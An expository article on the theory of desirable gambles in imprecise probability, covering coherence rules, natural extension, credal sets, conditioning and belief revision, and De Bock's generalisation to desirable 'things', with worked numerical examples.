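# Desirable gambles and the theory of desirable things

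## What is a desirable gamble, and which rules govern it?

The theory of desirable gambles is a mathematical way of representing a person's beliefs about something uncertain. It belongs to the field of imprecise probability, which deals with beliefs too incomplete to fix one exact probability for every event. The theory starts with a collection of gambles, or risky transactions, that the person would like to enter, rather than the usual number for each event, and adds rules for working out which other gambles she must then want as well. De Bock (2023), in *A Theory of Desirable Things*, treats such collections as the foundation of the field, with sets of probability distributions, upper and lower expectations and partial preference orderings all as special cases. De Bock also found that the theory's central results still hold when other objects replace gambles (pizzas, in one of the paper's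 examples), as long as there is some rule for inferring the desirability of one object from that of others. Gambles came first, though, and most of the intuitions behind the general theory come from them.

### Gambles and the status quo

Let X be a set of states, which are the possible outcomes of an experiment or, more loosely, the possible answers to a question. Exactly one state is true, and the subject, the person whose beliefs are at issue, does not know which. The list of states must be complete, although the textbook chapter *Desirability* allows whoever draws it up to leave out outcomes that she regards as practically impossible.

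A gamble is a bounded real-valued function f on X. If the true state is x, the subject receives f(x), and if f(x) is negative she pays. The lecture slides *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* give the example of a gamble that loses 3, gains 2 or gains 5 depending on which of three ways the speaker had travelled to Lugano. Whether to take it depends on what one knows about the journey, so a subject's attitudes to gambles can be used as a record of her beliefs.

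With only two states, a gamble is a pair of numbers. The pair (2, −1) stands for a gain of 2 in the first state and a loss of 1 in the second. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) draws such pairs as vectors in the plane. The numbers are units of utility, not money. Each extra unit is assumed to be worth as much to the subject as the one before, and later arguments rely on this assumption.

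The zero gamble pays 0 in every state, so it represents the status quo of not gambling. De Bock and de Cooman (2018), in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, call a gamble f desirable if the subject strictly prefers it to the zero gamble. This means she would rather commit to receiving f(x), whatever the state x turns out to be, than abstain.

Some authors do not require strict preference and work instead with acceptable gambles, which the subject is merely willing to take. The zero gamble is acceptable, since taking it changes nothing, but it is not desirable, since nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself. Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025) use both notions in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*. For them, a subject who accepts both f and −f is indifferent about f, while a subject who finds f desirable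 wants to have it and does not want to give it away. They also remark that some published sets of "desirable" gambles are really sets of acceptable gambles with the zero gamble removed. In what follows, "accept" is shorthand for "find desirable" in the strict sense.

The definition compares a gamble only with the status quo, but it also lets us compare gambles with one another. Suppose the subject holds g and could exchange it for f. The exchange brings her f(x) − g(x) in state x, so she strictly prefers f to g exactly when the gamble f − g is desirable. A list of her desirable gambles therefore determines all her strict preferences between pairs of gambles.

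### Describing someone who has no exact probabilities

A person with exact probabilities can judge nearly every gamble f by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state and adding up the results. If the total is positive, she wants the gamble. If it is negative, she wants the reverse gamble −f, in which every payoff changes sign. Only a total of zero leaves the matter open. Most people don't have exact probabilities for most questions, but they can still have definite views about some gambles.

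Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. In one version, the subject thinks that failing to win is more probable than winning, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. She gives no numerical probabilities, but each opinion translates into a gamble, because someone who thinks A more probable than B should want the gamble that pays 1 if A happens and loses 1 if B happens. With payoffs in the order win, draw, loss, her three opinions correspond to the desirable gambles (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1).

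Two copies of (1, −1, 0) and one of (0, 1, −1) add up to (2, −1, −1), so she should also want a gamble that gains 2 on a home win and loses 1 otherwise. But her opinions don't commit her to taking either (1, 1, −3) or its reverse.

A set of desirable gambles, written D, can describe incomplete beliefs. It contains gambles that the subject finds desirable, but De Bock is explicit that it need not contain all of them, so leaving a gamble out of D does not mean it is undesirable. Quaeghebeur and colleagues make the same point by giving the subject three possible responses to a gamble. She can accept it, reject it (declaring that accepting it would be unreasonable), or remain unresolved, for instance because she knows too little about the experiment. The unresolved response is the default in a set of desirable gambles, whereas a model with a single probability distribution leaves almost no gambles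 unresolved.

### The rules of coherence

Not every set of gambles is a sensible thing to desire. A set D is coherent if it obeys three rules. In De Bock's notation, A_not is the set of gambles that may never be desirable and A_des the set of gambles that must always be desirable. For gambles, a popular choice is

- A_not = all f with f(x) ≤ 0 in every state x;
- A_des = all f with f(x) ≥ 0 in every state x and f(x) > 0 in at least one.

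The remaining ingredient is the positive hull. For any set A of gambles, posi(A) consists of all finite sums of elements of A with positive coefficients:

posi(A) = { λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ : n ≥ 1, each fᵢ in A, each λᵢ > 0 }.

Coherence of D then means:

- D1. No gamble in A_not belongs to D.
- D2. Every gamble in A_des belongs to D.
- D3. posi(D) = D, so that positive combinations of desirable gambles are desirable.

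D1 is justified because a gamble in A_not can at best break even, so the subject has no reason to strictly prefer it to abstaining. D2 is justified because she cannot lose from a gamble in A_des and might gain, so she should want it. Neither rule depends on her beliefs about the states, so both apply before she has given any opinion.

D3 is different in kind because it takes the subject from some desirable gambles to others. It combines two steps, rescaling and adding. Suppose she desires f. Doubling f doubles what she stands to gain and lose, which leaves the balance between them unchanged on a linear scale of utility. If she also desires g, adding g to f improves on f alone for the same reason that g improves on nothing, since on a linear scale already having f(x) does not change what g(x) is worth to her. Both steps fail if the payoffs are in money and the sums are large. Someone glad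 to risk one pound for the chance of two may reasonably decline to risk her house for the chance of two houses. For this reason, Miranda and Zaffalon replace posi with other inference rules in *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022). D3 is hard to fault when the stakes are modest or the payoffs are in utility.

Geometrically, a coherent set is a convex cone, meaning that it contains the whole ray through each of its members and the sum of any two members. With two states, the cone includes the upper-right quadrant of the plane, except the origin, and excludes the lower-left quadrant. The subject's beliefs determine how far the cone extends into the other two quadrants, where gambles gain in one state and lose in the other.

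Coherence is a standard for beliefs, not a description of how people think. Walley grants that it is unlikely to describe anyone's intuitive reasoning accurately, and he suggests weaker conditions for descriptive work.

Published versions of the rules differ slightly. De Bock and de Cooman's version of D1 bans only the zero gamble, but together with the other rules it also excludes every gamble that can lose and cannot win. Suppose D contained some f that is never positive and sometimes negative. Then −f lies in A_des, so D2 puts −f in D, and D3 puts f + (−f) = 0 in D, which D1 forbids. Walley instead bans gambles that can lose and cannot win, and leaves zero optional. A set obeying his version may contain both f and −f, which makes sense if "desirable" means only "acceptable".

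In a more substantial variant of D2, which De Bock notes is often used, A_des contains only the gambles with a positive infimum, those that guarantee the subject at least some fixed positive amount. The gamble (0, 1) is then no longer compulsory, which is appealing because a subject who is certain that the second state will not occur may see no value in it. The two versions differ more when there are infinitely many states. If the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the gamble that pays 1/n in state n brings a gain in every state, but its infimum is zero, so the weaker rule does not require the subject to want it. Casanova, Kohlas and Zaffalon (2021), in *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities*, describe a related notion, "almost desirable" sets, which combine this weaker requirement with an equally weak ban that forbids only the gambles that lose at least some fixed amount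 in every state. Under the positive-infimum version of D2, the argument of the last paragraph fails because −f need no longer be compulsory, so D1 has to exclude all of A_not explicitly.

### From a few judgements to all their consequences

Nobody lists a whole cone of gambles. A subject gives a few judgements, a set A of gambles that she finds desirable, and the rules supply the rest. The natural extension of A is the smallest coherent set that contains it. It is the most cautious way to complete her judgements, since it adds the gambles to which she has committed herself and no others. For the standard rules it has a simple form:

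natural extension of A = posi(A ∪ A_des).

Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets*, gives a test for whether any coherent set contains A. If posi(A ∪ A_des) does not contain the zero gamble, it is the smallest coherent set containing A. Otherwise, no coherent set contains A.

Any coherent set that contains A also contains A_des, by D2, and therefore all of posi(A ∪ A_des), by D3. So if posi(A ∪ A_des) contains zero, no coherent set contains A. If it does not contain zero, posi(A ∪ A_des) is itself coherent. It includes A_des, it is closed under positive combinations, and since it does not contain zero, it contains no other element of A_not, by the argument above.

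In the limiting case, a subject has no opinions at all. Her natural extension is then A_des itself, because adding gambles that cannot lose and might win gives another gamble of that kind. She wants any chance of a gain that carries no risk and is undecided about everything that involves a risk. Casanova and colleagues therefore treat A_des as vacuous information, which changes nothing when combined with other beliefs.

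For a less trivial case, let the states be rain and no rain tomorrow, in that order, and let the subject accept two gambles:

- (2, −1), which gains 2 if it rains and loses 1 if it does not;
- (−2, 3), which loses 2 if it rains and gains 3 if it does not.

She must also accept (1, −0.4), although she has not mentioned it, because it follows from what she has accepted. Multiplying (2, −1) by 0.4 gives (0.8, −0.4), which is desirable by D3. The gamble (0.2, 0) is desirable by D2 because it cannot lose and might win. Their sum is (1, −0.4), which is desirable by D3 again. This sum is the first gamble at 0.4 times its original stakes, which she would be glad to have, plus a small bonus if it rains.

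In this example one can write down the entire natural extension. A gamble (u, v) is a combination a(2, −1) + b(−2, 3) when 2a − 2b = u and −a + 3b = v, and solving for the coefficients gives

a = (3u + 2v)/4 and b = (u + 2v)/4.

Neither coefficient may be negative, and they may not both be zero. The subject is therefore committed to every gamble (u, v) other than (0, 0) for which 3u + 2v ≥ 0 and u + 2v ≥ 0. Gambles in A_des already satisfy both inequalities, so including them adds no further gambles. For (1, −0.4), a = 0.55 and b = 0.05, so the same conclusion also follows without a bonus. Each inequality also corresponds to a bound on the probability of rain.

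The even bet (1, −1) fails the test because u + 2v is −1, and its reverse (−1, 1) fails because 3u + 2v is −1. The subject is therefore undecided about betting on or against rain at even stakes. She could later accept either gamble without contradicting herself, but not both, since their sum is zero. The gamble (−1, 0.4) is also outside her set, but she could never coherently add it because she has already accepted its reverse. In general, a nonzero gamble can be coherently added to a coherent set if and only if its reverse is not already in the set.

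Her commitments also determine her preferences between gambles she has never considered. She must prefer (3, 0) to (2, 0.4), since the difference is (1, −0.4). She has no preference either way between (3, 0) and (2, 1), since the difference is (1, −1).

Some judgements cannot stand together, and it is not always obvious which. Suppose that another subject accepts (2, −3) and also (−3, 4). Each can win and each can lose. Even their sum, (−1, 1), looks harmless. But take seven of the first gamble and five of the second:

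7(2, −3) + 5(−3, 4) = (14 − 15, −21 + 20) = (−1, −1).

By D3 she must want this combination, and with it she loses 1 whether it rains or not. Adding the compulsory gamble (1, 1) gives exactly zero, so the zero gamble is in the natural extension and the judgements fail the consistency test. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, describe judgements that pass the test as avoiding partial loss. If zero is a positive combination of accepted and compulsory gambles, then the accepted ones in it must add up to a gamble that never gains. Someone who knew her judgements could offer her those transactions one by one, and she would welcome each of them even though she could not gain from the whole package.

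The test shows that the subject has to give up at least one of her judgements, but not which one. D1 to D3 give no reason to keep (2, −3) rather than (−3, 4), so she has to re-examine her reasons for each. With finitely many states and judgements, linear programming software can search for a ruinous combination by solving a standard problem, which is to find non-negative coefficients that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities.

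### Where the theory came from

The theory originates in the work of Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted the expectation of a gamble as the price a person considers fair for it, and derived the laws of probability from one requirement, that such prices be consistent. At a fair price, the person would buy the gamble as readily as sell it. In the early 1960s, C. A. B. Smith suggested relaxing this condition for people whose probabilities are indeterminate. Sets of gambles appear in Smith's work, but, as Quaeghebeur and colleagues point out, only as a useful device in a proof.

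In a 1975 technical report, *Notes on conditional previsions*, P. M. Williams laid down axioms for a set of acceptable gambles. Asking whether a gamble is acceptable is more elementary than asking for its price, as de Finetti had done. Williams derived prices from the set, in the form of lower and upper expectations, and showed that these are equivalent to sets of probabilities. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Notes on desirability and conditional lower previsions*, credit the report with all the main modern ideas. Few people noticed it at the time, and it did not appear in a journal until 2007.

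Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought these ideas to a wide audience and gave the field its name. Quaeghebeur and colleagues believe that Walley was the first to study sets of desirable gambles in their own right, whereas Williams had concentrated on expectations. Walley also made natural extension a central idea and added an axiom, conglomerability. Roughly, if one divides the states into separate cases and a gamble is acceptable within each case, it should be acceptable outright. This already follows for finitely many cases by adding the pieces together, but not for infinitely many, because posi allows only finite sums. Whether to impose conglomerability anyway is an old dispute in the foundations of probability. Zaffalon and Miranda observe that the theories of Williams and Walley essentially coincide when the set of states is finite.

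Walley later argued that sets of desirable gambles, or the equivalent preference orderings, may be the best mathematical basis for a unified theory. His 1999 symposium paper, whose title he reused for a journal article in 2000, ranks the field's main models by generality, from possibility measures through lower probabilities and sets of probability measures to sets of desirable gambles and partial preference orderings. Examples with three or four outcomes show what information the less general models lose. In the football match, for instance, the comparisons that produced the upper and lower probabilities of the three results cannot be recovered from those probabilities, but sets of desirable gambles retain that information.

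## How do sets of desirable gambles relate to probabilities and to learning?

A set of desirable gambles contains no probabilities, but it determines bounds on them through the prices at which the subject would trade. If she buys a gamble f for a price α, her net payoff is f − α, so D commits her to the purchase when f − α belongs to D. The lower prevision of f is the highest price below which she is committed to buying it:

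L(f) = sup { α : f − α is in D }.

The upper prevision is the lowest price above which she is committed to selling it:

U(f) = inf { α : α − f is in D }.

Selling f for α is the same transaction as buying −f for −α, so U(f) = −L(−f), and we only need to study lower previsions. "Prevision" was de Finetti's word for an expectation. If L(f) = U(f) for every gamble f, Zaffalon and Miranda call L a linear prevision, which is an ordinary expectation.

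The subject in the earlier example accepts (2, −1) and (−2, 3), with rain as the first state, so she is committed to every nonzero (u, v) with 3u + 2v ≥ 0 and u + 2v ≥ 0. If she buys a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, at price α, she is left with (1 − α, −α). This gamble is desirable when 3 − 5α ≥ 0 and 1 − 3α ≥ 0, which both hold when α is at most 1/3. Selling the ticket for α leaves her with (α − 1, α), which is desirable when α is at least 3/5. She has no commitment to buy or sell at the prices in between. For any ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the lower and upper previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities, so for her, rain has lower probability 1/3 and upper probability 3/5.

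Coherence of D constrains these prices. If the subject would buy f for α and g for β, then by rule D3 she must also be willing to buy f + g for α + β, so L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). The inequality can be strict. She pays up to 1/3 for the ticket on rain and up to 2/5 for a ticket on no rain, which adds up to 11/15, but the two tickets together are certain to pay 1, so she values the pair at exactly 1. The shortfall of 4/15 is the difference between 1/3 and 3/5. With exact probabilities this difference is zero, and the prices of the parts add up to the price of the whole.

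### Credal sets

The credal set of D consists of the probability distributions that agree with the subject's judgements, meaning those that give every gamble in D a non-negative expectation. If p is the probability of rain, the gamble (2, −1) requires 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 1/3, and the gamble (−2, 3) requires −2p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≤ 3/5. The other gambles in D add no constraint, because they are positive combinations of these two, and a positive combination of gambles with non-negative expectations also has a non-negative expectation. The probability of rain therefore lies between 1/3 and 3/5.

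These numbers equal the buying and selling prices. In general, L(f) is the lowest expectation of f over the credal set, and U(f) is the highest. The inequalities that describe the cone can also be read as conditions on expectations, since (u + 2v)/3 is the expectation of (u, v) when rain has probability 1/3, and (3u + 2v)/5 is its expectation when rain has probability 3/5. Checking these two extremes is enough, because every distribution between them is a mixture of the two. The subject is undecided about the even bet (1, −1) because its expectation is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when p is below it, and the credal set contains distributions of both kinds.

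*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability measures. The set just constructed fits this definition, because if two distributions both give f a non-negative expectation, any mixture of them does too. The paper also goes in the opposite direction, from a credal set to the gambles whose lowest expectation over that set is at least zero. The two constructions are inverses, except for a detail about the border of the cone that we return to below. A larger cone corresponds to a smaller credal set. A subject without opinions has the smallest cone, A_des, and her credal set contains every distribution.

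The correspondence rests on a theorem about separating planes. *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2014) gives a version that also serves as a consistency test. If there are finitely many states and A is a finite list of judgements, then posi(A ∪ A_des) omits the zero gamble if and only if some distribution gives every state a positive probability and every gamble in A a positive expectation. Given such a distribution, every positive combination of gambles in A and A_des has a positive expectation, so none is zero. Conversely, if the cone omits zero, some plane through the origin has the whole cone strictly on one side. The plane's coefficients are positive because A_des lies on that side, and dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities.

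The test quickly explains an inconsistency that earlier took some searching to find. A subject who accepts (2, −3) and (−3, 4) needs a probability of rain above 3/5 for the first gamble and below 4/7 for the second. Since 4/7 is less than 3/5, no distribution satisfies both conditions.

Bounds on the probabilities of events are less informative than bounds on expectations. In the football match, the subject's three comparisons give a triangular credal set. At one corner, all three results are equally probable. At another, a win and a draw have probability 1/2 each and a loss is ruled out. At the last, a win has probability 1/2, and a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. A win therefore has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. These bounds allow the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), in the order win, draw, loss, which makes a draw more probable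 than a win. The bounds on expectations exclude it, because the lower prevision of (1, −1, 0) is zero. De Cooman and Miranda point out that this difference disappears when probabilities are exact, because the probabilities of events then determine every expectation.

### Single probabilities and maximal sets

A single distribution divides the gambles into those with positive, negative and zero expectation. For a fair coin, the gambles with zero expectation form the line u + v = 0, and in higher dimensions they form a hyperplane. A coherent set D has exactly one distribution in its credal set when D contains every gamble whose expectation under that distribution is positive. D then cannot contain a gamble with negative expectation, because it already contains the reverse of that gamble. The distribution alone does not determine which gambles with zero expectation belong to D.

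Quaeghebeur and colleagues distinguish two ways to treat gambles with zero expectation, based on two readings of "fair price". De Finetti seems to have meant that the subject is indifferent between a gamble and its price, and so accepts a zero-expectation gamble in either direction. Under Walley's reading, she commits only to buying below the fair price and selling above it. De Finetti's reading has the awkward consequence that someone who gives the first of two states probability 1 must accept (0, −1), which she values at exactly zero, even though it can lose and cannot win. Quaeghebeur and colleagues adopt Walley's reading, which attributes fewer commitments to the subject.

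A coherent set is maximal if no larger coherent set contains it. Casanova and colleagues give the equivalent condition that, for every gamble f other than zero, the set contains either f or −f. A subject with a maximal set either buys or sells f at any price α, unless f is the constant α. Her buying and selling prices therefore coincide, and her credal set contains only one distribution.

The converse fails. The gambles (u, v) with u + v > 0 form a coherent set whose only distribution is the fair coin's, but neither (1, −1) nor (−1, 1) belongs to it. We can add either gamble with its positive multiples, but not both gambles, so two different maximal sets correspond to the fair coin.

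Maximal sets matter because every coherent set D is the intersection of the maximal sets that contain it. If a nonzero gamble f is outside D, the subject can add −f to D without incoherence, then keep adding gambles until the set is maximal. This maximal set contains −f, so it omits f. Similarly, the price L(f) is the lowest expectation of f over a set of distributions. In both cases an incomplete state of belief is what several complete ones have in common, but maximal sets are more fine-grained than distributions.

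### What the credal set leaves out

In the rain example, (2, −1) and (−2, 3) lie on the border of the cone, and the subject desires both. A second subject desires only the gambles with 3u + 2v > 0 and u + 2v > 0. Her set is also coherent, and her credal set is again the interval from 1/3 to 3/5. But she is undecided about (2, −1), which the first subject desires. A coherent set can include or exclude each of the two border rays independently, so four coherent sets share this credal set.

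Lower previsions do not distinguish the four either. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (2009) calls a gamble marginally desirable if it equals some gamble minus that gamble's lower prevision. These gambles make up the entire surface of the cone, so the lower prevision determines where the surface lies, but not which gambles on it the subject desires.

The difference in money is slight and unlikely to affect a practical decision. The first subject pays exactly 1/3 for the ticket on rain, while the second pays any price below 1/3 but hesitates at 1/3. The border becomes important when a subject learns that an event she gave probability zero has happened, because all her opinions about what to think next are then on the border.

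### Conditioning

Let B be an event, that is, a set of states, and let I_B be its indicator, which is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. Under the gamble I_B f, the subject receives f(x) if the true state x is in B, and the bet is called off otherwise. Under the conditioning rule, f is desirable given B if I_B f is in D. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* proves that the gambles desirable given B form a coherent set on the states in B. This set describes bets that the subject is ready to make now, on condition that B occurs. Using it after she observes B requires the further assumption that she keeps these conditional commitments.

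Suppose the football subject wants to know what to think if the home team does not lose. Her opinion (1, −1, 0) pays nothing on a loss, so it still holds, and it implies that a win then has probability at least 1/2. Her other two opinions, (−1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), have nonzero payoffs on a loss, but these cancel in their sum, (−1, 2, 0). Given that the team does not lose, she is therefore willing to lose 1 on a win in order to gain 2 on a draw, which implies that a win has probability at most 2/3. Neither bound can be tighter, because Bayes' rule gives 1/2 at the corner (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) of the credal set and 2/3 at the corner (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

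Conditional prices follow the same pattern as before:

L(f | B) = sup { α : I_B (f − α) is in D }.

*Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) makes this the definition of coherence for conditional lower previsions: they are coherent if one can derive them in this way from a coherent set of desirable gambles. Bayes' rule is a special case. If D corresponds to a single distribution P, the expectation of I_B (f − α) is P(I_B f) − αP(B), writing P for the expectation as well. When P(B) is positive, this decreases as α grows and reaches zero at

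α = P(I_B f) / P(B).

The conditional purchase is desirable below this price and the conditional sale is desirable above it, so L(f | B) and U(f | B) both equal the ratio in Bayes' rule.

### Events of probability zero

If P(B) is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and has no value. The rule for gambles still applies. Let there be three states a, b and c, and let D contain

- every f with f(a) > 0;
- every f with f(a) = 0 and f(b) + 2f(c) > 0.

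This set is coherent. A gamble that is never positive meets neither condition, and a gamble that cannot lose and might win meets one of them. The sum of two members of D is also in D. If either member is positive at a, so is the sum. If both are zero at a, their values of f(b) + 2f(c) are both positive, so the sum's value is too.

The credal set of D contains only one distribution, which assigns probability 1 to a. For every ε > 0, the gamble (ε, −1, −1) is in D, so a distribution p in the credal set must satisfy εp(a) ≥ p(b) + p(c). This holds for every ε only if p(b) and p(c) are both zero. Bayes' rule then leaves the probability of c given {b, c} undefined, because {b, c} has probability zero.

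We can answer it from D with a ticket that pays 1 on c, is bought for α, and is cancelled if the state is a. Buying it gives the net gamble (0, −α, 1 − α), which is in D when −α + 2(1 − α) > 0, or α < 2/3. Selling it gives (0, α, α − 1), which is in D when α > 2/3. The probability of c given {b, c} is therefore 2/3. If the second condition were 2f(b) + f(c) > 0 instead, the answer would be 1/3, but the credal set and the unconditional lower prevision would be the same, so neither is enough to tell the two subjects apart.

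A subject with these beliefs considers a so much more probable than b and c that any gain on a, however small, outweighs any loss on b or c. The states b and c matter only when nothing is at stake on a, and she then considers c twice as probable as b. This is rather artificial with three states, and one might suggest that she give b and c small positive probabilities instead. That suggestion is less helpful with a continuum of states. If a point is drawn from a smooth distribution on a line, each point has probability zero, but it still makes sense to ask which of two given points is more probable, supposing that one of them was drawn.

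Lester Dubins's older remedy for exact probabilities takes conditional probabilities as basic and specifies them for every non-empty event. Maximal sets of gambles supply such a system automatically, since conditioning a maximal set on any non-empty event gives a maximal set on that event, with its own single distribution. De Cooman and Miranda report Couso and Moral's result that maximal sets are more general than these systems. For incomplete beliefs, the difficulty arises in more cases, because conditioning a lower prevision need not give a unique coherent answer when the event has lower probability zero, even if its upper probability is positive. De Cooman and Miranda consider avoiding such problems one of the main reasons to start from gambles.

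### Accepting and rejecting

Some attitudes do not fit into a single set D. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice, and the subject thinks the order of the results doesn't matter. She would accept a gamble that gains 1 on heads-tails and loses 1 on tails-heads, and she would also accept the reverse gamble. D cannot contain both, because their sum is zero. D also cannot express a firm refusal. Someone may reject every gamble whose largest gain is less than twice its largest loss, including an even bet in either direction. Leaving both bets out of D would only describe her as undecided about them.

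Quaeghebeur and colleagues therefore use two sets, one of accepted and one of rejected gambles, with four requirements:

- No Confusion: the subject does not accept and reject the same gamble.
- Deductive Closure: she accepts all positive combinations of accepted gambles.
- No Limbo: she rejects every gamble whose acceptance would commit her to something she has rejected.
- Indifference to Status Quo: she accepts the zero gamble.

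The third requirement is the least familiar. Suppose she accepts (2, −1) and rejects (3, −2), and has said nothing about (1, −1). She has to reject (1, −1), because accepting it would commit her to accepting the sum (2, −1) + (1, −1) = (3, −2). If she accepted no gamble except zero, rejecting f would commit her only to rejecting its positive multiples. A collection of statements is consistent if no rejected gamble is a positive combination of accepted ones.

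Desirability, like indifference, is now a derived notion. The subject desires f if she accepts f and rejects −f. Adding a desirable gamble to an accepted one always gives a desirable gamble. A lower prevision captures only part of such a model. Translating the model into prices and back loses the border gambles, as it does for D, and also any rejection of a gamble whose negation she does not accept. For example, it loses the cautious subject's rejection of both even bets.

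### Conditioning as a change of belief

In philosophy and logic, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (AGM) proposed rules for how a person whose beliefs are a logically closed set of propositions should respond to news. They distinguish expansion, which adds the news to the old beliefs and draws all the consequences, from revision, which gives up old beliefs where necessary to stay consistent. In December 2025, Coussement and colleagues examined whether conditioning obeys the AGM rules for revision, using accept-reject models in which the subject rejects a gamble only if she accepts its reverse.

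They start from a new description of what an observation contributes. Once the subject knows that B has occurred, payoffs outside B no longer matter, so she becomes indifferent between any two gambles that agree on B. Expansion adds this indifference to her existing model. In the rain example this leads to a contradiction, because she has accepted (−2, 3) and, after learning that it rained, must treat it as equivalent to (−2, −2), a certain loss. Her acceptance was reasonable when she made it, but she cannot keep it. Conditioning drops it and uses only her acceptances of gambles that already had a cancellation clause. Gärdenfors was inclined to regard conditioning a probability as expansion, but Coussement and colleagues classify it as revision, and the example supports their view.

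Their revision operator has three cases. If B is empty, the outcome is contradiction. If conditioning on B gives a coherent model, that model is the outcome. Otherwise, the subject discards all her earlier opinions and keeps only the observation and the compulsory judgements. This happens, for instance, when someone accepts every gamble that does not lose on a and then learns that a is false. Conditioning sets every gamble's payoff on a to zero, so none of them loses on a and she would accept them all, including certain losses. Coussement and colleagues acknowledge that starting afresh is drastic and that gentler options exist.

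The AGM rules, translated to this setting, fare as follows.

| Rule | Content | Result for conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revision yields a coherent model or outright contradiction | Holds |
| 2 | The revised model includes the news | Holds |
| 3 | Revision never yields more commitments than expansion | Holds |
| 4 | If the news is consistent with the old model, revision yields at least the commitments of expansion | Can fail |
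| 5 | If the news is possible, the revised model is consistent | Holds |
| 6 | Equivalent pieces of news lead to the same revision | Set aside, as it has no direct counterpart |
| 7 | Revising by B and C together yields no more than revising by B and then expanding by C | Holds |
| 8 | If C is consistent with the model revised by B, revising by both yields at least as much as revising by B and then expanding by C | Can fail |

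Rule 4 is the special case of rule 8 in which B is certain from the start, so one counterexample refutes both. Suppose there are four states and the subject's only opinion is that she accepts h = (−1, 1, −1, 1). In probability terms, she thinks the second and fourth states together have probability at least 1/2. She then learns that the truth is one of the first two states, which is consistent with her model. Under expansion, she would now accept every gamble that loses 1 in the first state and gains 1 in the second. Under conditioning, she would accept these only if she had already accepted (−1, 1, 0, 0), which she had not, so she ends up with no opinion about which of the two states is true.

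She would also have lost her opinion if she had learned instead that the truth is one of the last two states. Before the observation, the probability of an even-numbered state was between 1/2 and 1. Afterwards it is anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever she observes. Statisticians call this dilation. It occurs only with incomplete beliefs, and it disturbs many people that a person can know in advance that any answer to a question will leave her less certain.

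Both troublesome rules hold in the two settings for which Gärdenfors discussed belief change. In the first, models express only which propositions the subject is practically certain of, and revision adds the news to the old propositions if they are compatible and otherwise replaces the old propositions with the news. In the second, models have an exact conditional probability for every non-empty event, and conditioning is always possible and agrees with Bayes' rule. Coussement and colleagues show that an event is consistent with a model of this second kind only if it has probability 1 given every event compatible with it, so rule 4 applies only to news the subject was already certain of.

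They leave open whether to conclude that rules 4 and 8 are not binding on everyone or that conditioning is not a reasonable way to revise incomplete beliefs. The counterexample seems to support restricting the rules. The subject accepted h as a package, and the possible gain in the fourth state may have been her whole reason for risking a loss in the first state. When she learns that the fourth state is false, that reason is gone, and her original judgement does not commit her to wanting the rest of the package.

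## What changes when gambles are replaced by arbitrary things?

Almost everything so far has used arithmetic, such as adding gambles, rescaling them, subtracting prices from them and setting their payoffs to zero outside an event. But the basic pattern of the theory, in which some judgements of desirability lead to others, needs none of this. De Bock presented a version of the theory that keeps this pattern without the arithmetic, first in an invited talk in October 2021 and then in the 2023 paper.

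### Things, and what makes them desirable

Let T be any set. We call its elements things, and desirability is a property that each thing may or may not have. De Bock does not define the property further, because the mathematics does not depend on what it means. A set of desirable things, D, is a subset of T whose members the subject believes to be desirable. As with gambles, D need not be complete, and the subject is undecided about the things she leaves out.

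In De Bock's running example, T is the set of all types of pizza, and a pizza is desirable if De Bock's friend Arthur likes it. The set D = {pepperoni, meatballs} represents the belief of the subject, De Bock, that Arthur likes these two pizzas. It gives no information about the other pizzas.

Desirability means something different in this example than in the theory of gambles. A gamble is desirable to a subject because she prefers it to the status quo, whereas a pizza is desirable because of Arthur's tastes, which De Bock can be wrong about. A thing's absence from D therefore also means something different. A subject who is undecided about a gamble may have no preference to discover, but Arthur either likes the tuna pizza or he doesn't, so its absence from D reflects only what De Bock doesn't know.

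The rules also change from standards of rationality to partly factual claims when they concern a friend's tastes rather than a subject's own preferences. Someone whose own preferences break the rules has reason to reconsider them. De Bock stipulates, "on grounds of rationality", that pizza Hawaii is never desirable, but if Arthur ordered one and enjoyed it, it would be sensible to drop the stipulation. The mathematics is the same under both readings, so the choice between them can depend on the application.

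### Three rules and a closure operator

Two subsets of T and one operator fix the rules:

- No thing in A_not is desirable.
- Every thing in A_des is desirable.
- If all the things in a set A are desirable, then so are all the things in cl(A).

The operator cl takes any set of things and returns everything whose desirability follows from theirs. De Bock requires it to be a closure operator, which means that it satisfies four axioms for all subsets A and B of T:

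- cl1. A ⊆ cl(A). Each judgement is one of its own consequences.
- cl2. If A ⊆ B, then cl(A) ⊆ cl(B). Further judgements never cancel a conclusion.
- cl3. cl(cl(A)) = cl(A). Drawing conclusions from conclusions yields nothing new.
- cl4. cl(∅) = ∅. Nothing follows from no judgements at all.

The first axiom is harmless, but cl2 excludes a common way of reasoning. Someone who hears that Arthur likes the aubergine pizza may guess that he is a vegetarian and infer that he likes the spinach pizza too, then withdraw the inference on hearing that he also likes pepperoni. No closure operator can represent this, because cl2 requires every inference to hold whatever else the subject comes to believe.

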